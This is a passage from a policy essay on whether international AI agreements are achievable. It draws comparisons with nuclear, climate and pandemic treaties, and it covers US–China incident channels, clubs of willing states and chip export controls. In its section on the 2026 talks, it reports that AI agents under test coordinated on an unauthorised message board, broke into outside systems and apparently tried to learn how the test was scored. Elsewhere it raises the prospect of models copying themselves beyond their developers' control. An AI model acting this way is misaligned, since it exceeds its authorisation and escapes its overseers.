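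The rules for entry into force also matter. The Kyoto Protocol spent seven of its ten years waiting for countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions to ratify it. After the United States refused to join, it could not take effect without Russia. An AI treaty that required its members to hold a given share of the world's computing power between them would have the same weakness. On Epoch AI's figures, a threshold above 28% would give the United States a veto.

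Leicht's argument about speed is that governments will change their minds about AI during the negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. While the EU was negotiating it, ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue, and ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. They had little reason to trust compromises that the advisers had reached with other priorities in mind, and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same in any long international negotiation on AI. Talks that begin with deepfakes or jobs, for example, may have to cover weapons before anyone signs a deal.

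The AI Act still passed, and changes of mind can also make agreement easier. But the EU has permanent institutions and could adopt the law by qualified majority. International talks that work by consensus would probably cope less well with the same upheaval. This is a good reason to begin with a short text that two governments could finish within a year or two, before views shift very far.

Leaders can act much faster if they ask little of each other. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents during a three-day summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit also extended a trade truce by two months and produced no major breakthroughs.

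### Companies that lobby against limits and ask for them

Governments owned the first nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them. Private companies have most of the AI experts and chips, so a government that wants to limit AI has to regulate companies it may rely on for advice. For instance, Trump has consulted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI policy, and Nvidia profits when companies build larger data centres.

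Private industry sometimes supports treaties. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it in 1997. They wanted to shed their association with poison gas and avoid the convention's restrictions on trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. An AI treaty could give companies a similar incentive by restricting sales of chips and cloud computing to countries that did not join.

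ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety, although both restrict access to their products there and want the United States to keep its lead. In the September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation and that Washington should keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

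These requests for coordination are useful evidence that limits would not ruin the industry, because companies rarely ask for rules that they expect to destroy them. They are less useful for persuading Beijing to take part, because a Chinese official can reasonably suspect that a leading company wants to stop others from catching up. The requests would be more persuasive if they included a specific American concession.

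### A danger that would also reach the developer

Unlike a missile, which endangers the people it is launched against, an AI system that escaped its developer's control would also endanger the developer and its government. This is perhaps the best argument that AI is easier to agree on than weapons, because each side would have a reason to stop even if it were certain that the other would cheat. Inspections would also not need to be as strict, since a state has less reason to cheat if it fears what it would be building.

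The argument works only for governments that take the danger seriously. Physicists could show politicians a nuclear explosion in 1945, and climate scientists can measure warming, but nobody can yet point to a catastrophe in which people lost control of an AI system. Trump has argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, but his remark did not commit the Chinese government to a view on how likely a disaster is.

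Leicht goes further and argues that most governments had not understood AI's importance at all. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into three tiers, and only the top tier would have had nearly unlimited access to advanced American chips. India and several EU members were not in it. Leicht expected governments that understood the stakes to bargain hard over their tier, but saw little sign of this.

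That evidence is now out of date. Axios reports that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. But the warning was mainly about attackers using AI, and governments can agree on that danger while disagreeing about whether developers might lose control of their own systems. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals would need less common ground than an agreement to stop building such models.

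Health and climate also show that a shared danger is not enough to make states agree. Covid-19 killed millions of people worldwide, but states have not finished the Pandemic Agreement's annex. Everyone will suffer from climate change, but unequally and mostly later, so each government has a reason to leave action to others. Governments would have less opportunity to shift the harm from an AI disaster onto others. A country that stopped its own dangerous AI project might also get much of the benefit itself.

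### The side that expects to win

A government that thinks it is winning has less reason to accept limits. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and in September he claimed that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead and that the United States should not squander its advantage in computing power. Chinese state media emphasise how quickly the gap is closing.

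A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how rivalry interacts with shared danger. Two countries can either race or stop. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10, while stopping is worth 0 to both. The race also has a probability *d* of ending in a disaster that costs each country 50. A country that gives itself a probability *w* of winning expects the race to be worth:

(1 − d)(20w − 10) − 50d

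It should prefer to stop if this is below zero, which is the case when *d* is greater than (20w − 10)/(20w + 40).

| Country's own estimate of its chance of winning | Smallest danger that would make it stop |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any danger at all |
| 60% | About 4% |
| 80% | About 11% |
| 90% | About 14% |

Two countries can both overestimate their chances of winning an AI race. If each puts its chance at 60%, at least one is wrong, but neither will stop because of a danger it considers 3% likely. Better information about who is ahead could therefore help negotiations, though it could also persuade the country that is ahead to keep going.

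The terms of the deal also matter. Suppose stopping would preserve the leader's advantage, so that it is worth 3 to the leader and −3 to the follower. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would now stop for a danger of about 5% instead of 11%. But a follower that considers the race even, and would previously have stopped for any danger, would now stop only for one above 6%. Terms that attract the leader can therefore deter a follower that still hopes to catch up. The Soviet Union was roughly in that follower's position when it considered the Baruch Plan.

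The calculation treats AI as a contest with one winner, but real competition may leave both countries richer, which would make the pressure to race weaker than calculated. The pressure may also be stronger than calculated if a government fears that it would lose its independence by coming second.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. But Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, because either would risk falling behind if it spent time on safety. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models may therefore make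 an agreement both more urgent and easier to reach.

Negotiators could reduce disputes over rank by choosing what to limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower number, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A treaty that froze American and Chinese computing power at today's ratio of about 7:1 would cause the same resentment. A single ceiling on the size of training runs would formally treat both countries alike, but it would restrict the United States more at first. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

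### The four fields side by side

AI is closest to nuclear arms in the number of states that matter and to climate in the value of what states would give up. Having few parties and a narrow supply chain would make an agreement quicker to negotiate and easier to enforce, but only if both governments wanted one. That depends mainly on how dangerous they think the next models are and whether either expects to win. Leicht is therefore probably right that a broad treaty will not happen under present conditions, but "never" is too strong, because both beliefs could change faster than the supply of chips.

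| Factor | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear arms | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary parties | **Favours** limits on training, which need two states and a few companies; **opposes** limits on using open models | **Opposes:** an outbreak can start anywhere | **Favours:** nine states have the weapons, and two have most of them | **Opposes:** dozens of countries have large emissions |
| Supply chain | **Disputed:** few suppliers, but nearly all on one side | **Opposes:** nature supplies the pathogens | **Favours:** few plants can make bomb material | **Opposes:** many countries produce fossil fuels |
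| Value given up | **Opposes:** income and military strength | **Disputed:** modest costs, but no agreement on who pays | **Favours** caps, since extra warheads add little; **opposes** abolition | **Opposes:** existing industries, though clean energy is getting cheaper |
| Speed | **Opposes:** several model releases a year | **Disputed:** the subject changes slowly, but attention fades between outbreaks | **Favours:** weapons stay in service for decades | **Disputed:** slow enough for treaties, but delay does lasting damage |
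| Private control | **Disputed:** companies lobby against rules, and some ask for them | **Opposes:** manufacturers own the vaccines and the know-how | **Favours:** states own the weapons | **Opposes:** fuel producers lobby against limits |
| Shared danger | **Disputed:** it would reach the developer too, but governments disagree on how likely it is | **Favours:** infection crosses every border | **Favours:** rivals can destroy each other | **Disputed:** everyone suffers, but unequally and late |
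| Relative gains | **Opposes:** each side hopes to win | **Favours:** countries gain little from another's outbreak | **Disputed:** an obstacle until the rivals are roughly equal | **Disputed:** countries fear losing industry to those that do less |

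## Narrow agreements between rivals after accidents and scares

Leicht forecasts that countries will make narrow AI deals in a hurry after something goes wrong, and there are some good precedents for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments wrote a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents about two months after AI agents broke into a company's computers. But Covid-19 killed millions of people and led to little quick agreement, so an alarming event is not enough by itself.

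### What an alarming event changes

After an accident such as a reactor fire, rival governments can both see the danger for themselves, whereas either might suspect a trick if the other only warned of it. An accident also brings the subject to heads of government, who can settle in a day issues their ministries have left unresolved for years. And for a time it weakens the people who would normally object, because they have to defend the old arrangements in public.

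These effects wear off, often before negotiators reach the questions that require major sacrifices. Scares therefore favour agreements that require little sacrifice, need few signatures and are already drafted.

### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The Soviet embassy in Washington was sending coded cables through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than the diplomatic route. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teletype line, which opened on 30 August. Washington had already included fast communication between leaders in a disarmament proposal in April 1962, before the crisis.

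The memorandum set no rules for when to use the line and did not require either side to answer. The line still proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, and not to join the fighting.

The naval agreement took much longer. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Washington proposed talks in April 1968, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970. That month a Soviet destroyer hit the British carrier *Ark Royal* and two Soviet sailors died, though this may not have prompted Moscow's decision. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, at a summit that also produced their first limits on nuclear missiles. The accidents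 kept the issue under discussion, but the two countries probably signed when they did because relations had improved.

Under the agreement, ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side, and ships watching a formation must keep clear of it. Negotiators left out a fixed minimum distance, which the Soviets wanted but the Americans thought would hamper surveillance. The two navies kept up their yearly review meetings even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

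The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. Experts met at the IAEA on 21 July and finished two draft conventions by 15 August, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on providing help afterwards. States began signing both on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect a month later. The experts worked this quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985.

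Governments did not agree on binding safety rules for reactors until 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no penalties for noncompliance.

### Why Covid-19 was different

WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The UN Security Council took until 1 July to support a global ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether the text should mention WHO. States opened talks on the Pandemic Agreement in 2022 and have still not finished its annex.

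| Event | Agreement | Time to an agreed text | What existed beforehand | What the text left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | 8 months | US proposal of April 1962 | Rules on when to use the line |
| Naval collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | 5 years | General rules for preventing collisions at sea | Minimum distances |
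| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 5 months | IAEA guidelines of 1985 | Safety standards; a duty to report weapons accidents |
| Covid-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | International Health Regulations of 2005 | The annex on pathogens and vaccines |

The scale of a disaster does not determine how quickly governments reach an agreement. The Cold War agreements committed governments to sending messages and steering ships carefully, and none required one country to pay another, whereas the Pandemic Agreement has to divide vaccines between rich and poor countries. Covid-19 also set off a dispute about whether China had caused or concealed the outbreak, just when its cooperation mattered most. Chernobyl could have caused a similar dispute, but the Soviet Union admitted the accident and sent scientists to Vienna in August 1986 to explain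 it in detail.

States can respond quickly to disease too. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they adopted new health regulations in May 2005. They had started revising the old ones in 1995 but made little progress until SARS gave them a reason to finish.

All these cases are remembered events that led to an agreement, so they make scares look more productive than they are. A scare that governments keep secret cannot put any pressure on objectors. The Soviet Union hid a major 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals for three decades. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

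### From Geneva to the September channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No accident prompted this agreement. It was easy to reach because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and for the same reason it probably changed very little.

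Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US president. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing, because general diplomats and White House officials ran it with no agency involved that could both test advanced models and make decisions about them.

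The subject came up again at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no statement about the dialogue.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

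The letter in which AI company employees asked Washington to prepare to slow automated AI research also dates from July.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing had accepted it by 25 September, when Xi's state visit to Washington ended.

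The break-ins may explain the proposed alert channel better than they explain the dialogue. Beijing announced the dialogue in May, two months before the break-ins, while the alert channel was proposed after them and deals with exactly this kind of event. No official has publicly confirmed the connection. Similarly, the hotline had already been proposed before the Cuban crisis led to an agreement on it.

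### The two September texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their passages on AI side by side.

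| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

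The wording is so close that the two sides almost certainly worked from one draft. The most visible difference is in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This matters little in practice, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Still, two governments that give different accounts of what they agreed to call something could easily differ over what counts as an incident.

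China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, instead emphasized misuse, describing an agreement to use the dialogue well and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Misuse means people doing harm with AI, whereas the July break-ins were accidents during tests. A channel for one may not work for the other, because a government may want to investigate a criminal quietly but warn others about an accident at once.

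"The next exchange" implies an earlier one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms this, citing China's commerce ministry, which said the first dialogue was part of that month's trade consultations. The arrangement gives AI a regular place in talks that both governments value, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

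### What came out of Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips.

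Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. The three accounts of what they agreed about AI do not match.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought there should be at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

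In Xinhua's account, Xi's call to keep AI under human control was a proposal, not a joint decision. The account records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but it does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

Bessent made the largest claim the next day, in an interview carried by AsiaOne. He gave at least two versions of the agreement on military AI. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second would let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation. The second would require almost nothing new of either army. It also fits better with American policy in Geneva, where the United States was resisting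 binding rules on autonomous weapons that same month. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Lima statement was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding would be more important if Bessent's first account of it were accurate and China confirmed it. Until then, it is safer to treat it as one official's description of a conversation.

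The November talks seem to have produced nothing else that outsiders can check. Neither government appears to have published results from a separate round of the dialogue or an account of the promised exchange on testing. The two governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

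### What the incident channel still lacks

An AI incident could easily look like an attack. If agents escaped from an American test and entered a Chinese bank's network, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened, as Johnson's did in 1967. But the arrangements for the channel are less specific than the agreements of 1972 and 1986. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, and EconoTimes found no public information about its staff.

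| | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Notification convention, 1986 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Collisions and other incidents between the two sides; dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead | Accidents whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Not public |
| Who sends and receives messages | Naval attachés in the two capitals | Named contact points on duty at all hours, and the IAEA | Not public |
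| Duty to reply | None, but the navies review incidents every year | Prompt answers to an affected state's questions, as far as practicable | None announced |
| How it ends | Renews every three years unless a party gives six months' notice | A state can leave on a year's notice | Either side can stop answering |

The 1986 convention covers accidents that could affect people in another country, and neither it nor the other older agreement uses a numerical threshold. An AI channel could similarly cover any case in which a model has, or may have, entered computers in the other country without permission. This rule would not go out of date as models improve, and officials could apply it before they understood why the model behaved as it did.

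The two governments may have settled some of these points in private, and a channel between two parties needs public rules less than a treaty with many parties does. But AI companies will usually be the first to know about an incident, so they need to know which incidents to report. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it normally allows them 15 days, which is too long for a warning meant to prevent a misunderstanding.

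The lack of a duty to reply is more worrying, because China has refused to use such channels when relations were bad. In August 2022 it suspended several military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous during a political crisis, when the channel may be closed.

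Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would define AI incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The 1998 agreement did not prevent a fatal collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, and China suspended its meetings, among others, in 2022. Unlike the Geneva channel on AI, however, those meetings resumed, in April 2024.

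The people who negotiated the 1972 rules commanded the ships, but Asia Society doubts that either government has a suitable body to run a procedure for AI. Bessent leads the talks for the United States with a small Treasury staff that has little background in AI. The Commerce Department's testing centre knows the models best but has no power over their release, and in April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days. China similarly scatters responsibility among ministries, the security services and the army.

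Asia Society suggests starting with a danger that neither country wants to see spread, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. It considers hacking harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of attacking American infrastructure. But the incidents of 2026 were all hacking incidents, so the two countries would first need the channel for the subject on which they trust each other least.

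A warning also has to be believable. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. The sender could make a warning more credible by sharing technical records of what the model did, but these might reveal how the model works. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of records to share that would show where an intrusion began without exposing the model.

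### Preparing a text or waiting for a crisis

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare treaty texts before a crisis, so they have something to adopt when one comes. History supports this quite well. The IAEA's guidelines shortened the work after Chernobyl, and SARS helped states finish a revision already under way. Preparation takes few resources, and experts can do much of it while their leaders still oppose any agreement.

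One objection is that drafters may prepare for the wrong crisis. States had modern health regulations when Covid-19 arrived, but they did not settle who would get vaccines. Short, separate texts would help, since governments could adopt only the one that fitted the event. A text that only one side has drafted is much less useful, because the other side has to study it for traps when time is short.

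Asia Society expects no single event to do for AI what the first nuclear explosion in 1945 did for the atomic bomb, because companies develop AI gradually and use it in many fields at once. If so, AI incidents will look more like the naval collisions than like Chernobyl, and a useful agreement may require several incidents and an improvement in relations. Preparation would then be more valuable, since a draft might have to wait for years, but the draft would also need regular updating.

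Relying on a crisis without preparing for it is much riskier. Governments in a hurry may settle for whatever is easiest to sign, as they did in 1986 when they postponed dealing with reactor safety. They may also blame each other. The July break-ins were an easy case because an American company's agents attacked an American platform, so neither government had to accuse the other. If a Chinese model did serious damage in the United States, the US government might respond first with sanctions. Bessent has already described Chinese models as "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them.

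The first serious AI accident may be impossible to reverse. The hotline, the naval agreement and the notification convention all followed events that the parties and their governments survived. If thieves published the weights of a very dangerous model, or a model copied itself beyond its developer's control, a treaty signed five months later could not undo it.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much preparation might help. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a scare that alarms both governments and a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster.

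- If 30% of scares lead to a useful agreement, the yearly chance of one is 6%. The chance that an agreement comes before a disaster is then roughly 6 ÷ (6 + 5), or 55%.
- If prepared texts raise the share to 60%, the chance is roughly 12 ÷ (12 + 5), or 71%.
- If every scare led to an agreement, it would still be only 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%.

On these numbers, preparation is well worth the effort, but disaster would still come first at least one time in five. The only way to improve those odds is to reach some agreements without waiting for a scare. The Lima statement shows that this is possible when both sides have to give up very little. Rules for the incident channel would also require little of either side, and the two governments could write them before the next accident.

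## Agreements among small groups of willing states

Governments that do not want to wait for the next accident can start with states that are already willing. A minilateral agreement, one among a small group of states chosen for their capacity or willingness to act, avoids much of the difficulty of reaching consensus. If each state independently has a 99% chance of accepting a text, four states will all accept it about 96% of the time, compared with 28% for 128 states. But a small group has to deal with outsiders that benefit without contributing, and with rivals that gain ground while its members hold back.

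### Why the stable group can be so small

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) models identical states that can each make a sacrifice that benefits every state. Suppose a state gives up 10 by acting, and every state, including the one that acts, gains 3. A state acting alone would get 3 − 10 = −7, so none does. If a group of k states acts, each member gets 3k − 10 and each outsider gets 3k.

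Three members would each lose 1 by acting, so a treaty among three would achieve nothing. With four members, each gains 2, and none wants to leave because the other three would then stop acting and the leaver would get nothing. A fifth state would get 5 by joining but already gets 12 outside, so it stays out. The stable group therefore has four members, the smallest whole number above 10/3, whether the world has ten states or 200.

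The result gets worse as cooperation becomes more valuable. In the table, the cost is fixed at 10 and there are ten states, while the benefit of each action to every state varies.

| Benefit to every state | Stable group | Total gain from that group | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

When each state's action helps a great deal, even two states gain by acting together, whatever the others do. They can't credibly threaten to stop if a third state refuses to join, so the third has no reason to join.

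In Barrett's model, states are identical and can see what the others are doing, neither of which is true of AI. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so a group of just those two would cover most large training runs, while a group with neither would cover very little. Hidden training would also make it harder to know when to stop cooperating. An outsider in the model gains only what the members' restraint gives everyone, but a country that kept training while its rival paused would also gain an advantage over that rival, so the temptation to stay outside is probably stronger in AI than these numbers suggest.

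However, a state would restrain itself without any treaty if it believed the protection from its own restraint was worth more than what it gave up, which in the example means a benefit above 10.

### Penalties and benefits that enlarge a group

In the first example, a state that joins a working group gives up 10 and gets an extra 3, a net loss of 7. Every state would therefore join if outsiders faced a penalty of more than 7, or if members alone received a benefit worth more than 7. Stricter agreements need stronger penalties or better rewards. If the action required giving up 20, for example, the penalty would have to exceed 17.

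*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies this idea to climate policy. In a simple model with identical countries and no penalties for staying out, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Members of the proposed club would set a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Simulations with 15 regions suggest that a fairly low tariff would lead most regions to join for carbon prices up to $50. At a price of $25 and a tariff of 2%, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out.

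Nordhaus prefers a single carbon price to separate national emissions targets because targets invite endless bargaining. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can always propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. A single training threshold would similarly give AI negotiators less to bargain over than national quotas of computing power.

Nobody has tried the full scheme. The G7 launched a climate club in 2022, but without the tariff. Nordhaus accepts that the tariff would conflict with existing trade law and proposes amending the law, partly to forbid retaliation. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, says economists generally expect import tariffs to raise prices and reduce efficiency.

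The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best real example of a group that grew this way. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed it. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them, but they could exempt a non-member that followed the same limits. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state belonged.

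Barrett credits the trade restrictions with deterring free-riding and contrasts the ozone agreement with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which had no such restrictions. But ozone was also an easy case. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban exceeded its costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The restrictions and the fund mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, whereas an AI agreement still has to persuade the leading developers themselves.

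AI controls also give countries less reason to keep a penalty in place than Nordhaus's tariff does. A country can gain from imposing a small tariff, but it loses sales when it bans exports. The members of Barrett's group of four gain only 2 each, so they would soon abandon an export ban that lowered each member's payoff by 3.

### What supplier groups slowed and what they missed

States have run export-control groups for decades, with mixed results. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

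In 1978, after strong American pressure, France backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan pursued uranium enrichment instead, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early list of controlled exports did not cover many of those parts, and the group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and used a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group, to make parts for Libya.

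The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with the G7 countries and now has 35 members. Its strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The regime contributed to Argentina's decision in the early 1990s to give up its Condor II missile, a project with Egypt and Iraq, but so did a lack of money and direct American pressure. In 1993 the United States persuaded Russia to sell India some advanced rocket engines without the technology to make them, and India did not successfully fly its own until 2014. But the engines were for satellite launchers, and India's missile programme continued. The regime also could not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles to Iran and Pakistan.

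These groups seem to have delayed access to restricted items, sometimes by a decade or more, when the items were hard to make and few countries sold them. They did much worse against stolen designs, ordinary industrial parts and suppliers outside the group. Advanced AI chips resemble the rocket engines because few companies can make them, but model weights are more like Khan's designs because a single theft is enough to obtain them.

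### The AI groups at the end of 2026

| Group | Members | What holds them together | Lever on outsiders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied chip controls | The United States, with the Netherlands, Japan and other chip suppliers | Security ties, and US legal power over foreign products made with American technology | Refusing chips and the machines that make them | In force, but each government sets its own rules |
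| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Hopes of investment, secure supplies and access to American AI | Favouring trusted suppliers over others | Declarations and proposed working groups |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part | A common standard for their companies | Almost none | A voluntary code and company reports |
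| Middle-power coalition | None yet; candidates include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada | Less dependence on Washington and Beijing | Withholding essential parts of the chip supply chain | Proposals |

**Chip controls.** The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, adopted their own controls in 2023. No treaty or common inspectorate links these national rules, and Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries.

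A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the US agency that administers export controls, says the rule's purpose is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers anywhere need a licence if they know that covered chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres linked to work as a unit count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

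The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule could therefore make it much harder to train a large model in a single rented data centre. But a Chinese company could still rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators, which would be enough to serve many users of a finished model.

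The rule also introduces licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Purchases by US-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller reports them, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden administration's three-tier system for chip exports, including its controls on model weights.

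Seven countries founded the **Pax Silica** coalition in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June, and the European Commission expects this to bring new business opportunities and more secure supplies (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

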